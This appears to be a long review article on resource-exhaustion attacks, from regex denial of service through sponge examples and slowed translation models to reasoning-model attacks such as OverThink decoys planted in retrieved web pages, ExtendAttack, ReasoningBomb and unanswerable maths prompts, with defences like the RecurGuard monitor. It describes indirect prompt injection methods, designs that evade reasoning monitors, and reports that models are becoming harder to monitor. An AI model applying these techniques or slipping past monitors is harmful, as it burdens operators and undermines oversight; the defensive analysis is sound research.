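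Programs can also limit the length of the text, but how well this works depends on how fast the number of steps grows with length. At 60 characters, a quadratic pattern takes a few thousand steps, while the exponential example above would take about $6 \times 10^{17}$. The library Celo rejects email addresses longer than 60 characters before it runs its pattern, yet Bhuiyan and colleagues shut down a test server running Celo with inputs of only 25 characters. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend length limits only for polynomial patterns. In one such case they examined, the developers had set the limit too high, and no one noticed for two years that the pattern was still vulnerable.

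### Checking and rewriting patterns

A third approach is to find slow patterns before anyone uses them. Some tools analyse the pattern itself, which is often quick but raises false alarms. Others run the pattern on many generated texts to find ones that slow it down. This takes longer and can miss weaknesses.

Tools for detecting ReDoS vulnerabilities often disagree. Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, ran five of them on about 3,500 patterns. Together, the tools flagged 1,411 patterns, but 74% of these were flagged by only one tool, and all five tools agreed on just five patterns. Some disagreement is expected because the tools look for different kinds of slow pattern and assume different engines. Still, a programmer has little reason to trust any single tool when it reports no problem.

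Mahassadi and colleagues used the tools' combined results to classify 537 patterns as vulnerable, then tried to repair them with a program that rewrites slow patterns. For 364 of them (68%), the program produced a version that passed the same checks, but some of these versions no longer matched the same texts. A common change was to limit a repetition to 500, which makes the pattern faster but also makes it reject longer texts that it used to accept.

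### How common the weakness is

Davis and colleagues scanned almost 450,000 npm and PyPI modules. About 1% of the distinct patterns were slow in tests, and these appeared in more than 13,000 modules. The true share may be higher, because the scan skipped patterns that programs build at runtime and relied on detectors that miss some cases. Davis's 2020 dissertation, *On the Impact and Defeat of Regular Expression Denial of Service*, puts the share at risk at up to 10%.

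Attackers cannot necessarily exploit every slow pattern. Fewer than 300 of the more than 4,000 slow patterns in the 2018 study were exponential. The tests allowed texts of 100,000 to a million characters, whereas common web servers accept only about 8,000 characters in a request's header. The pattern must also receive text from an outsider. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that only 7 of the 35 papers they reviewed considered whether an attacker's input could reach the pattern in a complete application. One of those seven, by Staicu and Pradel, found that 339 of 2,846 popular sites, or about 12%, were vulnerable. That figure is probably a better guide to the risk in 2018 than the share of slow patterns, although their method of inferring what software a site used could overcount or undercount vulnerable sites.

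It is even less clear how often attackers exploit the weakness. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a denial-of-service attack that had used it, but Mahassadi and colleagues report evidence of exploitation for 277 of 286 such vulnerabilities published between 2019 and 2023. They used a US government catalogue and data from three industry partners, but none of the vulnerabilities is in the catalogue, so all the evidence comes from the partners. A rate of 97% would be extraordinarily high for any class of software flaw, and it may reflect how the partners record exploitation more than how often attacks succeed.

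### How developers repair it

Davis and colleagues told the maintainers of 284 modules about slow patterns in their code and showed them examples of three repair strategies, to find out which ones developers prefer. When they wrote their paper, 48 had made a repair. Of these, 35 revised the pattern, 15 replaced it with other code and only 3 limited the length of the input; some combined two strategies. All 48 repairs were sound, but nearly all of these developers had asked the researchers to check their work. Of 37 earlier repairs made without this help, three had left the program vulnerable.

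Many maintainers don't regard the problem as urgent. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined about a million automated requests on GitHub that proposed updates to fix such vulnerabilities. Developers accepted 52% on average, a lower rate than for other security updates. In public discussions, some maintainers object that only the person running their tool could supply the harmful text, so any attackers would be attacking themselves. That objection fails if someone later puts the same code on a public server.

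Revising patterns one by one also takes far more effort than repairing the engine. Ruby's maintainers added about 1,100 lines of code to their engine in 2022. The new version protected most of the patterns in programs that upgraded to it, even if the programmers had never heard of the problem.

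## Sponge examples and translation models: the first cases in neural networks

A basic neural network passes every input through the same fixed series of layers. A photo of a cat takes as many multiplications as a photo of a bus, so an attacker can't find an image that takes more work to process. The amount of work depends on the input when engineers add shortcuts that skip unnecessary calculations, or when the network writes text, which takes one round of computation per token. Researchers attacked both kinds of system between 2020 and 2022, before reasoning models came into use.

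*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *sponge example* for an input of ordinary size that uses as much energy or time as possible. The paper described two ways an input can do this.

### Zeros that a chip can skip

Between layers, many networks replace every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so some specialised chips save energy by skipping those multiplications. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces this saving.

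Image classifiers scale or crop every picture to the same size, so an attacker could raise their energy use only by reducing the number of zeros that the hardware can skip in its calculations. In a simulation of a chip that skips zeros, processing the sponge images took 1 to 3% more energy than processing natural photos. On graphics processors, which run most neural networks, the differences were too small to observe reliably.

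The effect was small partly because the chip was saving little energy to begin with. In the simulation, the network ResNet-18 used 87% as much energy on natural photos as it would have on a chip that skipped nothing, so even an image that produced no zeros could raise its energy use by only about 15%. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later found simpler images that worked about as well and took a fraction of the computation to produce, but the same limit applies to them.

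An attempt to reproduce the original results failed. According to Gu and colleagues, the attempt appears in *The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025), which is mainly about a different attack that alters the model instead of the input. It reports an energy increase of at most about 3% on the image classifiers tested. The original paper claimed no more than that for image classifiers, so sponge examples are a poor way to attack them whichever result is correct. The 3% figure does not apply to language models, where the reported effects were far larger and came mostly from the second mechanism.

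### Text that becomes more tokens

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word pieces, and it splits any unfamiliar word into several tokens. Shumailov and colleagues cite "Athazagoraphobia", which becomes 4 tokens when spelled correctly and 7 with one typing mistake, although both versions have 16 characters. Strange input can also make a translation model write a much longer output. The total computation then grows faster than either the input length or the output length, because the model uses all the earlier tokens to compute each new one.

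The researchers compared sponge examples with natural text and with random strings of the same length. These are some of their results for energy use on a graphics processor, as multiples of the energy for natural text:

| Task | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| English to French | 2.7 | 4.3 |
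| English to Russian | 2.8 | 26.4 |
| English to German | 1.4 | 30.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 30 is therefore the top of a wide range, and it depends on the attacker having full access to the model. Sponge examples made for one translation model raised energy use in three others to only 1.8 to 2.8 times the normal level.

Their most striking result came from Microsoft's Azure translation service, whose design they did not know. An automated search that could observe only response times found 50-character texts that took up to 6 seconds to translate, 6,000 times the average of 1 millisecond for normal text. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

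The 6-second response time is more convincing than the 6,000-fold slowdown, which assumes that Azure normally takes 1 millisecond. That is surprisingly fast for a fresh translation, since translation models on the researchers' own graphics processor took roughly 50 to 250 milliseconds for a normal sentence. The researchers suspected that Azure was reusing stored translations, which might explain the difference. If a fresh translation took 50 milliseconds, the slowdown would be 120-fold, which is still serious. The search also required many queries, about 200,000 in all. The researchers reported the weakness to Microsoft.

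### Networks that stop once they are confident

Another shortcut is to stop before the last layer. An *early-exit* network has small classifiers attached at several depths. Each one predicts the image's class, and if its confidence is above a set threshold, the network returns that prediction and skips the remaining layers. A typical, clear image may need only the first few layers.

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) measured how well such networks use their exits. Their efficacy score is roughly the average share of the full computation that a network avoids. One network, based on the standard VGG-16 design, scored 0.77 on normal images. Their attack, *DeepSloth*, made changes to the images that were too small to see but left the internal classifiers unsure of their answers. It cut the efficacy of the networks they tested by 90 to 100%, so nearly every image went through nearly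 all the layers.

As with the zeros, the attack can remove the savings but cannot raise computation above what every image would use in a network without early exits. At an efficacy of 0.77, a normal image uses about 23% of that full amount, so an image that uses all of it needs about 4.3 times as much computation.

Delays can grow by more than this when the layers run in different places. In one test, a small device ran the first layers and sent an image to the cloud only if it needed the rest. Gu and colleagues report that the attack raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one set of images (a factor of about 22), and from 7.4 to about 11 on another (a factor of about 1.5). The paper's abstract gives a latency amplification of 1.5 to 5 times, which is not an amplification factor in the usual sense. Gu and colleagues point out that it compares the added delay with the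 roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spent altering each image.

DeepSloth was also easy to notice, because it lowered the networks' accuracy by 75 to 99%. Earlier attacks, designed only to cause wrong answers, hardly slowed the networks and often made them faster, since a network that quickly becomes confident of a wrong answer also stops early. A defence against wrong answers therefore does not necessarily prevent slowdowns. Training on altered images, the standard defence against wrong answers, gave only limited protection against DeepSloth.

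### One changed character

Translation models do not use a fixed amount of computation per input, because the length of their output varies. In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) looked for small changes to a sentence that would delay the end of its translation. In one demonstration, adding one letter to a German word raised the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

They then tested three public models on 1,000 sentences each. Changing one character or token raised average processor latency by 85 to 3,153%, or to between about 2 and 33 times the original, depending on the model and the kind of change. On a phone, 300 translations of one altered sentence used 30% of the battery, compared with less than 1% for the original sentence. Existing methods for provoking mistranslations had little effect on the running time.

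### The limit sets the multiplier

Much of the difference between the three models comes down to a number in a configuration file. The model that slowed by 3,153% could write up to 512 tokens. The other two had limits of 200, and the most damaging single change slowed them by only 352% and 86%. If a normal translation has $L_{\text{normal}}$ tokens and the software stops the model at $L_{\text{limit}}$, the number of generated tokens can grow by a factor of at most

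$$\frac{L_{\text{limit}}}{L_{\text{normal}}}$$

If a translation normally takes 20 tokens, an attack can lengthen it by a factor of at most about 26 under a 512-token output limit and 10 under a 200-token limit.

Google's T5, one of the models with a 200-token output limit, seems to have reached that limit. Changing one token made its outputs 4.1 times as long as normal, and changing a second raised this to 4.3 times, but changing a third added nothing. This would be expected if almost every output had already reached the limit, which would mean a normal translation was about 47 tokens long.

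Of the 1,455 public translation models that Chen and colleagues examined, 1,370 limited output to a maximum of between 500 and 600 tokens, and none of the configuration files they found set a time limit. Developers chose such high limits only to stop a model from running forever, and normal translations were far shorter. In a large collection of United Nations documents, the median Russian translation of a Chinese sentence was 42 tokens long and the longest was 180. A limit of 512 tokens therefore allows an output about twelve times the median length.

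According to Chen and colleagues' figures, lowering the limit to 200 would not have cut off any translation in the five language pairs they list, and it would have reduced the largest possible factor from 12 to just under 5. They argue that lowering the limit is impractical because a limit of 42 would cut off half of those Russian translations, but 42 is the median, and the limit can be set higher. Their objection is stronger for a service whose users paste in whole paragraphs, since the collection consists of sentences and fragments.

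In *LLMEffiChecker*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2022) extended the work to language models in general. Most of the 20,543 models they surveyed had output limits above 300 tokens. Among the ten most downloaded, the limits ranged from 50 tokens for GPT-2 to 4,096 for StableBeluga-7B. With a limit of 4,096, an answer that normally takes 40 tokens could become about 100 times as long. Reasoning models need far higher limits to leave room for their reasoning.

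Both groups that attacked translation models also proposed defences. Shumailov and colleagues suggested measuring the time or energy that natural inputs take, setting a cut-off from those measurements, and returning an error when an input exceeds it. Like a time limit on a regular expression, this also rejects the rare legitimate input that needs longer.

Chen and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to detect harmful sentences after the translation model has processed them but before it starts generating a translation. The classifier was at least 98% accurate in all but one test, where it was 87% accurate, and it added less than 1% to the running time. However, the same attack generated both the training and the test sentences, so these results are little evidence of how well the classifier would detect a different attack.

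### Which systems were exposed

By the four tests, public translators were clearly exposed. The amount of computation they used depended heavily on the text, anyone could supply that text, and operators had little reason to plan for the maximum because normal translations stopped far short of it. Whether the attacker used less computation than the victim depends on how often the input could be reused. Chen and colleagues needed between 7 and 106 seconds on a server with eight graphics processors to produce one altered sentence. If that sentence wastes about 20 seconds of the victim's time, the attacker may use more computation than the victim on the first attempt and come out ahead only by sending it repeatedly. But a service that stores recent translations can answer exact repeats with almost no computation.

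The answers for early-exit networks depend more on the setting. Hong and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter images before they reach the network, for example by taking over a camera, but many systems give outsiders no such access. Image classifiers on zero-skipping chips fail the third test because an attack that increases energy use by only 3% is hardly worth the effort.

Operators of translation models could also set a separate output limit for each sentence, because the length of the original is a good guide to the length of its translation. In the United Nations collection, no English translation was more than three times as long as its French original. The length of a question is a much weaker guide to how much output a reasoning model will need.

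## OverThink: decoy problems in documents that a model retrieves

It is even harder to predict how long a reasoning model will work when it also reads text the user did not write. If someone asks a chatbot what people are saying about a company's shares, the application may fetch several web pages and add their text to the prompt. The user never sees this text, and a stranger may have written some of it. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that a stranger who edits one such page can make the model write thousands of extra reasoning tokens while the user still gets the right answer.

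### One edit, many requests

The attacker adds a decoy problem to a page that the application is likely to fetch. The decoy is an irrelevant, harmless-looking task, such as a Sudoku, with wording that gets the model to solve it. The model does so in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question. Kumar and colleagues set the attacker three goals: the reasoning gets much longer, the answer stays about the same and does not mention the decoy, and security filters do not flag the page.

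*Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in material that a model will read on someone else's behalf. Most such attacks try to change what the model says or does, which gives the victim a chance to notice. With OverThink, the user might notice only a slower reply.

OverThink was inspired by Crosby and Wallach's complexity attacks, in which the attacker floods a hash table by sending thousands of colliding keys. Here the attacker edits a page once, and ordinary users send the requests. Limiting requests per sender would not stop this, because each sender is a genuine user. The attacker also doesn't pay for the tokens. The company that runs the application usually does, even if the reasoning uses up the output limit and the reply is empty.

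### Seven thousand extra tokens

The version of the paper revised in February 2026 covers nine models: OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5, as well as DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and reasoning models from Grok and Mistral. The researchers put general decoys, which fit any page, into the background text for 350 questions from three public collections. SQuAD asks about short extracts from Wikipedia. FreshQA asks factual questions, which the researchers paired with much longer Wikipedia text. MuSR consists of stories, such as murder mysteries, that take several steps of deduction to solve. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens for o1:

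| Task | Without decoy | With decoy | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| MuSR: where someone would look for an object | 720 | 7,320 | 10 |
| MuSR: assigning people to tasks | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 |
| MuSR: murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |

The paper's headline factor of 46 comes from the first row. The decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on every task, so the factor depends mostly on how much reasoning the question needed without the decoy. To estimate the damage, an operator would do better to count about 7,000 extra tokens per attacked request than to multiply the usual bill by 46.

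The application's bill also grows by a smaller factor than the reasoning does, because the bill includes the prompt. OpenAI charged four times as much for output as for input on o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. At that ratio, the decoy would make a SQuAD request about 33 times as expensive, but a FreshQA request only 3.7 times as expensive, because a FreshQA prompt contains more than 7,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The decoy added only about 330 tokens to the prompt, so each of its tokens caused roughly 20 tokens of reasoning.

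On SQuAD, the factors for the other eight models ranged from 13 for Mistral to 39 for Gemini 2.5. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 20 times as much on SQuAD but at most twice as much on the MuSR stories. The paper does not explain this difference.

Answers were mostly as good with the decoy as without it. o1 answered 95% of the FreshQA questions correctly with the decoy and 91% without it, and it made no mistakes on SQuAD either way. But Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, and Grok's fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each task had only 50 to 100 questions. A separate score for whether answers kept to the user's question never fell below 93%.

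The researchers also tried the attack on the ChatGPT website, giving it a document with a decoy and asking who had first landed on Mars. ChatGPT correctly answered that no one had, but took 93 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the clean document. This was a single question, so it shows only that the attack can work on a live product. In another small test, adding irrelevant details to two pictures made GPT-5 write twice as many reasoning tokens about one and 2.9 times as many about the other.

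### Decoys fitted to the page

A Sudoku in the middle of an article about Mars looks out of place, so OverThink also tests decoys written to fit the subject of a particular page. These are harder to notice and remove, but they had less effect. On o1, the general decoy multiplied the amount of reasoning by 9.7 and the fitted one by 2.3. After an automated search for more demanding versions, the factors rose to 18.1 and 7.8.

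These figures are rough because the comparison used only five questions, and o1's normal reasoning on them varied widely around an average of 751 tokens. The paper also reports a factor of 5.9 for the improved fitted decoy on DeepSeek-R1, but its token counts, 711 and 6,980, imply 9.8. It seems safe to conclude that decoys fitted to a page can increase reasoning tokens several-fold, but the exact factor is unreliable.

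In all of these experiments, the researchers inserted the decoy into the background text given to the model, so they did not test whether a search system would pick the altered page or whether Wikipedia's editors would remove the decoy first. *CODE* (2026), which describes a later attack on applications that retrieve documents, criticises earlier work for leaving out this connection between retrieval and reasoning. An application's exposure therefore depends heavily on which sources it searches and how it chooses among them.

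### Why a Sudoku takes longer than an olympiad problem

Before choosing their decoys, Kumar and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used on several kinds of problem. Sudokus took 21,080 tokens on average. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which are far harder for people, took 8,923, and a set of problems labelled "Quantum" took 1,464.

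The researchers hypothesize that the models keep going when they can check their own steps. In a Sudoku, a wrong digit may fit for a while but eventually produces a row with two fives. The model can detect the error, go back and try another digit. In an olympiad problem, it often cannot tell whether a step is right, so it settles on an answer sooner instead of going back. The backtracking regex engine similarly spends most of its time on texts that almost match.

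The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper does not test it. A Sudoku also has dozens of empty cells with several candidates each, so it may take many tokens simply because there is a lot to write down. A proper test would compare problems of similar length whose steps differ in how hard they are to check. The gap also depends on the model. On Sudokus, o1 used 3.3 times as many tokens as on olympiad problems, while DeepSeek-R1 used only 1.4 times as many. All three models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the ranking of the problems may differ for newer ones.

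People's sense of a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use on it. A reviewer looking for dangerous inputs might worry about an unsolved conjecture and ignore a newspaper puzzle, even if the puzzle uses more tokens. An operator has to measure token use separately for each new model.

### A second design and a retest

*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra work in the request itself. The attack rewrites part of the request in a code that the model must decode to understand what the user wants. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote 2,153 tokens instead of 769 and took 36 seconds instead of 17, while its accuracy stayed at 97.6%. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, which already required long reasoning, its output grew by a factor of only 1.4.

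A retest of an OverThink decoy on the same tasks had mixed results. On HumanEval, o3 mostly ignored the decoy and generated 951 tokens. The smaller o3-mini generated 9,200 tokens instead of 839, and its accuracy hardly changed. Two open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, generated two to three times as many tokens as usual, and their accuracy fell from about 97% to 74% and 66%. On a harder set of programming problems, their accuracy fell from over 60% to 15% and 22%. Users will notice when their code stops working, so the attack was no longer hidden.

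Zhu and colleagues conclude that a fixed decoy distracts weaker models but not more capable ones. However, they were promoting their own attack, and they put the decoy into programming and mathematics problems, where it is more obviously out of place than in a long web page. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with decoys, GPT-5, which is newer than o3, still wrote 5 to 20 times as many reasoning tokens as normal. Better models may learn to skip irrelevant puzzles, but it is too early to rely on this.

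An attacker can also aim to make the model less accurate. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined planted tasks that bias a model's answer. This bias is especially dangerous when the model is judging someone else's work.

### Filtering and paraphrasing

Kumar and colleagues first tried three commercial and open-source *guardrails*, programs that screen prompts for attacks or harmful content. None flagged the decoys, which is unsurprising because a Sudoku contains nothing harmful.

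They then tried to clean the retrieved text. In the filtering test, a second model (GPT-4o) kept only the parts relevant to the user's question. In the paraphrasing test, a model rewrote the text in other words, which may break up the puzzle. The results on MuSR stories were poor:

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 544 | 60% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% |
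| Filtering | General | 3,034 | 0% |
| Filtering | Fitted to the page | 454 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted to the page | 820 | 40% |

A planted puzzle is unlikely to raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, as the second row shows, so the sample must have been too small to measure accuracy well, which makes the other rows doubtful too. (The paper's text also gives 40% where its table has 30%.) The drop to zero is too large to dismiss in this way, though. The filter had apparently kept the puzzle and removed the story, because the filtered text was 378 tokens long, about the length of the decoy, and the answers were entirely about the decoy.

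With the fitted decoy, filtering brought reasoning back to the normal amount, but it probably removed facts the model needed. Paraphrasing held reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount and appeared to reduce accuracy less. Paraphrasing seems the better defense, although it requires a second model to process every page, even those without an attack.

Cleaning the retrieved text is a riskier fix than adding a secret seed to a hash table, because cleaning changes the evidence the model uses to answer.

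Kumar and colleagues also discuss defenses in the surrounding system, but they tested only one, o1's reasoning effort setting. With the decoy present, o1 used 4,940 reasoning tokens at low effort, compared with 7,313 at medium. Reasoning without the decoy fell by more than half, so the amplification factor rose from 9.7 to 14.3. They suggest that an application could instead decide how much reasoning to allow from the user's question alone, before the model reads any web pages, so that an attacker's page could not influence the limit. The drawback is that some short questions need a lot of reasoning because of what the documents contain.

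Their other untested suggestion was to watch the reasoning itself for signs of a decoy.

### Stopping the model when it drifts

Aziz and Kibria (2026), in *RecurGuard*, built a monitor of this kind. It reads the reasoning in pieces of 64 words as the model writes them. A small language model converts each piece, and the user's question, into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the monitor can give any two texts a similarity score. It calculates three signals for each new piece:

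- The *recurrence rate* is the share of the previous 20 pieces that closely resemble the new one. It rises when the model goes round in circles.
- *Volume growth* is the change in the average distance between recent pieces when the new one joins them. It is near zero or negative when the model has stopped covering new ground.
- *Task-conditioned progress* compares the new piece's similarity to the question with its similarity to the model's earlier reasoning.

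The last of these is a simple subtraction. If $c_t$ is the new piece, $q$ the question and $c_i$ any earlier piece, then

$$TP_t = \text{sim}(c_t, q) - \max_{i<t}\, \text{sim}(c_t, c_i)$$

Suppose the user has asked about Mars. A piece about Mars missions might score 0.6 for similarity to the question and 0.5 for similarity to the nearest earlier piece, a difference of 0.1. A piece about the fourth row of a Sudoku might score 0.05 and 0.9, a difference of −0.85. The monitor stops the model only if all three signals look suspicious for three pieces in a row.

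Requiring both drift and repetition avoids flagging some legitimate work. A summary of a news article may have little in common with the instruction "summarise this", but it keeps introducing new material. In the main test, task-conditioned progress alone achieved the same results as all the signals together, while either of the other signals alone raised false alarms on about 5% of normal questions.

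On a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, RecurGuard detected 99 of 100 OverThink attacks and 46 of 50 ExtendAttack requests. It raised no false alarms on 150 ordinary questions, from which Aziz and Kibria calculate that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 2.5%. On 100 samples each of programming, mathematics and summarising, its only false alarm was on a programming problem.

The attacked runs averaged 8,155 tokens, compared with 357 for normal runs, and 98% produced no usable answer. Most had probably hit a limit of about 8,192 tokens, so the reported 22.8-fold increase is close to the limit divided by the normal length, as it was for translation models. Unlike users of the models Kumar and colleagues tested, users of these small models would notice the attack at once because they would rarely get a usable answer.

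When RecurGuard detected an attack, it stopped the response early. This cut output tokens by about 92%, to roughly 650, which is less than twice the normal amount. The user still gets no answer unless the application tries again without the suspicious page.

### Length filters and false alarms

An alternative is to flag any unusually long output. Aziz and Kibria tested two such filters. Both caught every OverThink and ExtendAttack request, but they also flagged 69% and 80% of normal answers to programming problems, because code is often long.

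A false alarm can cut off a customer's legitimate request. Suppose an application for programmers handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly stop about 1,000 requests while catching about 99 of the attacks. With a 69% rate, it would wrongly stop about 69,000. If attacks are rare, most of RecurGuard's alarms could be false even though its false-alarm rate is very low.

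But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the length filters. Their thresholds were based on short factual answers, while the data used to set RecurGuard's included programming problems. A filter with a separate threshold for code would presumably do much better on code. A plain length filter may be enough where answers are always short, as in some customer support, since both filters had a false-alarm rate of only 1% on factual questions.

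Length filters also did better than RecurGuard against some attacks designed to evade it. Aziz and Kibria tested two such designs on 100 questions each. Attacks using one design still multiplied output by 11.9, and RecurGuard caught only 21% of them, while the two length filters caught 94% and 99%. RecurGuard caught none of the attacks using the other design and the length filters caught few, but these attacks multiplied output by only 2.2.

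Aziz and Kibria argue that an attacker has to give up most of the amplification to evade RecurGuard completely. Their results fit this argument, but an attacker does not need complete evasion. An attack that gets past the monitor four times out of five and still multiplies the output by 12 would be well worth repeating. Aziz and Kibria also tested only their own decoys, on one model, so a determined attacker might do better.

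### Reasoning that the monitor cannot read

RecurGuard needs the text of the reasoning, which many customers of commercial models never receive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned only summaries of its reasoning, and RecurGuard caught 5 of 30 attacks on it, even though the attacks multiplied output by 21. In three trials, Claude Opus 4.7 returned no reasoning text, so RecurGuard could not run.

For such cases, Aziz and Kibria offer a simpler check that compares the finished answer with the question. It caught all 33 of these attacks, but only after the model had generated every token and the customer had paid for them. It also flagged 89% of ordinary news summaries.

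The provider can see the full reasoning and could run a monitor on its own machines, but it has less incentive to do so when it charges by the token than when customers pay a flat subscription.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For the models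 tested before it, the limit was about 6 minutes.

This trend is probably less of a problem for cost attacks than for AISI's main concern, misbehaving agents. The cost comes from tokens, so a model that solves a puzzle without writing out the steps does not run up a large bill. An expensive decoy must still make the model write a long text, even if only the provider can see it. That text could become harder to interpret, though, and Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that certain prompts can push models to write more cryptic reasoning.

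A model's operator can also examine its internal calculations instead of its text. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how heavily five open models drew on the prompt and on their own earlier output while computing each new token. A classifier used these measurements to judge whether the model was answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much or stuck in a loop. It was right 89.8% of the time on average, and often flagged a problem before the model began repeating itself.

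When the researchers used these alarms to correct the model's internal weighting of earlier tokens, the share of runs that ended in a loop fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, and overall accuracy on normal questions did not drop. The tests covered attacks that make models repeat themselves or recheck their work endlessly, but not decoys like OverThink's, which give the model a real problem to solve.

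## Short prompts that cause very long reasoning

An OverThink attacker has to get someone else's model to read an altered page. An attacker can also use a chatbot as an ordinary customer and ask it a question that takes a lot of computation to answer. This costs the attacker nothing extra on a flat-rate subscription, and Liu and colleagues point out that spreading requests over several accounts gets around a message limit.

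### ReasoningBomb

In February 2026 Liu and colleagues published ReasoningBomb, an attack of this kind. They trained a small open model to write short puzzles in ordinary language that would make other models reason for a long time. Earlier searches for such prompts, such as ThinkTrap, required a model to finish each long answer. ReasoningBomb's training used predicted answer lengths instead, which took far less time.

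The researchers tested the puzzles on eight reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and on two ordinary language models. Puzzles in the most effective set averaged 180 tokens, and the reasoning models wrote an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens in response. Total output, including the answers, averaged 18,759 tokens across all ten models.

GPT-5 averaged 6,783 tokens of output, Gemini 21,646, Claude 24,701 and the open model MiniMax-M2 30,924, while the two ordinary models averaged only 2,688 and 4,148. The figures for the commercial models are less certain because the researchers sent those services only a tenth of the 150 puzzles to avoid burdening them. On a set of shorter puzzles, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 averaged 32,530 tokens under a cap of 32,768, so the cap largely determined the length, as it had for some translation models.

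### Why one attack has two multipliers

ReasoningBomb's headline ratio of 286.7 divides the length of the output by the length of the prompt, so it is not an amplification factor. These are the averages over all ten models:

| Prompts | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Output divided by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 32 | 1,158 | 36 |
| Everyday reasoning questions | 170 | 4,267 | 25 |
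| Competition maths problems | 123 | 11,926 | 97 |
| ReasoningBomb, shortest puzzles | 60 | 17,096 | 287 |
| ReasoningBomb, medium puzzles | 180 | 18,759 | 104 |
| ReasoningBomb, longest puzzles | 375 | 17,570 | 47 |

A harmless factual question already scores 36 on this ratio. The medium puzzles cause the most work, yet they score barely a third as high as the shortest puzzles. The ratio mostly reflects how short the prompt is, but adding or removing a hundred prompt tokens hardly changes the work required for a request that generates 18,000 tokens.

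The paper's amplification factor of six to seven seems to be based on the average of the two everyday sets, about 2,710 tokens. The shortest puzzles produce 6.3 times that many tokens, and the medium ones 6.9 times. The factor changes greatly with the baseline. The medium puzzles produce 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions, but only 1.6 times as many as the competition problems. The same attack would therefore increase token use per request far more, relative to normal, for a shop's support chatbot than for a service that tutors mathematicians.

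The factor of 1.6 also helps explain why filters fail. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with GPT-4o, which judged each prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of each response. The combination caught every prompt from two older attacks, one of which uses gibberish, but only 1.6% of the ReasoningBomb puzzles. It also flagged 1.1% of the competition problems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might judge better. But it would still have to distinguish a puzzle written to waste computation from one a customer wants solved, and the two may look the same.

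### Questions that have no answer

A question doesn't have to be difficult to cause very long reasoning. In the ICML paper *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to make ordinary maths problems incomplete or contradictory. For example, a question about a shopping bill might leave out one of the prices. The models tended to go over the problem again and again, contradicting and correcting themselves, instead of pointing out the flaw and stopping.

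The paper's headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase in output, is the ratio of DeepSeek-R1's longest answer to the altered competition problems (12,206 tokens) to its longest answer to the originals (467 tokens). DeepSeek-R1's average answer grew 25-fold. On the same problems, the average answers of the other three models, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, grew only about fourfold. On the simplest school problems, Gemini wrote just 1.3 times as much.

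DeepSeek-R1's baseline token counts look too low. The paper reports an average of 355 tokens on the original competition problems, a tenth of what Qwen3-Thinking used. For the simplest school problems, it gives DeepSeek-R1's baseline average as 202 tokens in one table and 685 in another. If the true baseline is higher, the prompts increased the model's token count by a smaller factor than reported.

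A later test also suggests that a factor of 26 is exceptional. In *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*, Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on newer models. Output grew by a factor of 1.75 on GPT-5 nano, 2.2 on Qwen 3.5 Plus, 4.0 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4.7 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. They were comparing the method with their own attack, which tells the model to play an inefficient character and increased output on these models by factors of 2.5 to 7.6, so they had little reason to maximize the older method's effect. Still, a factor of two to five is probably a better estimate of how much faulty questions lengthen recent models' output.

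### Noticing the fault and carrying on

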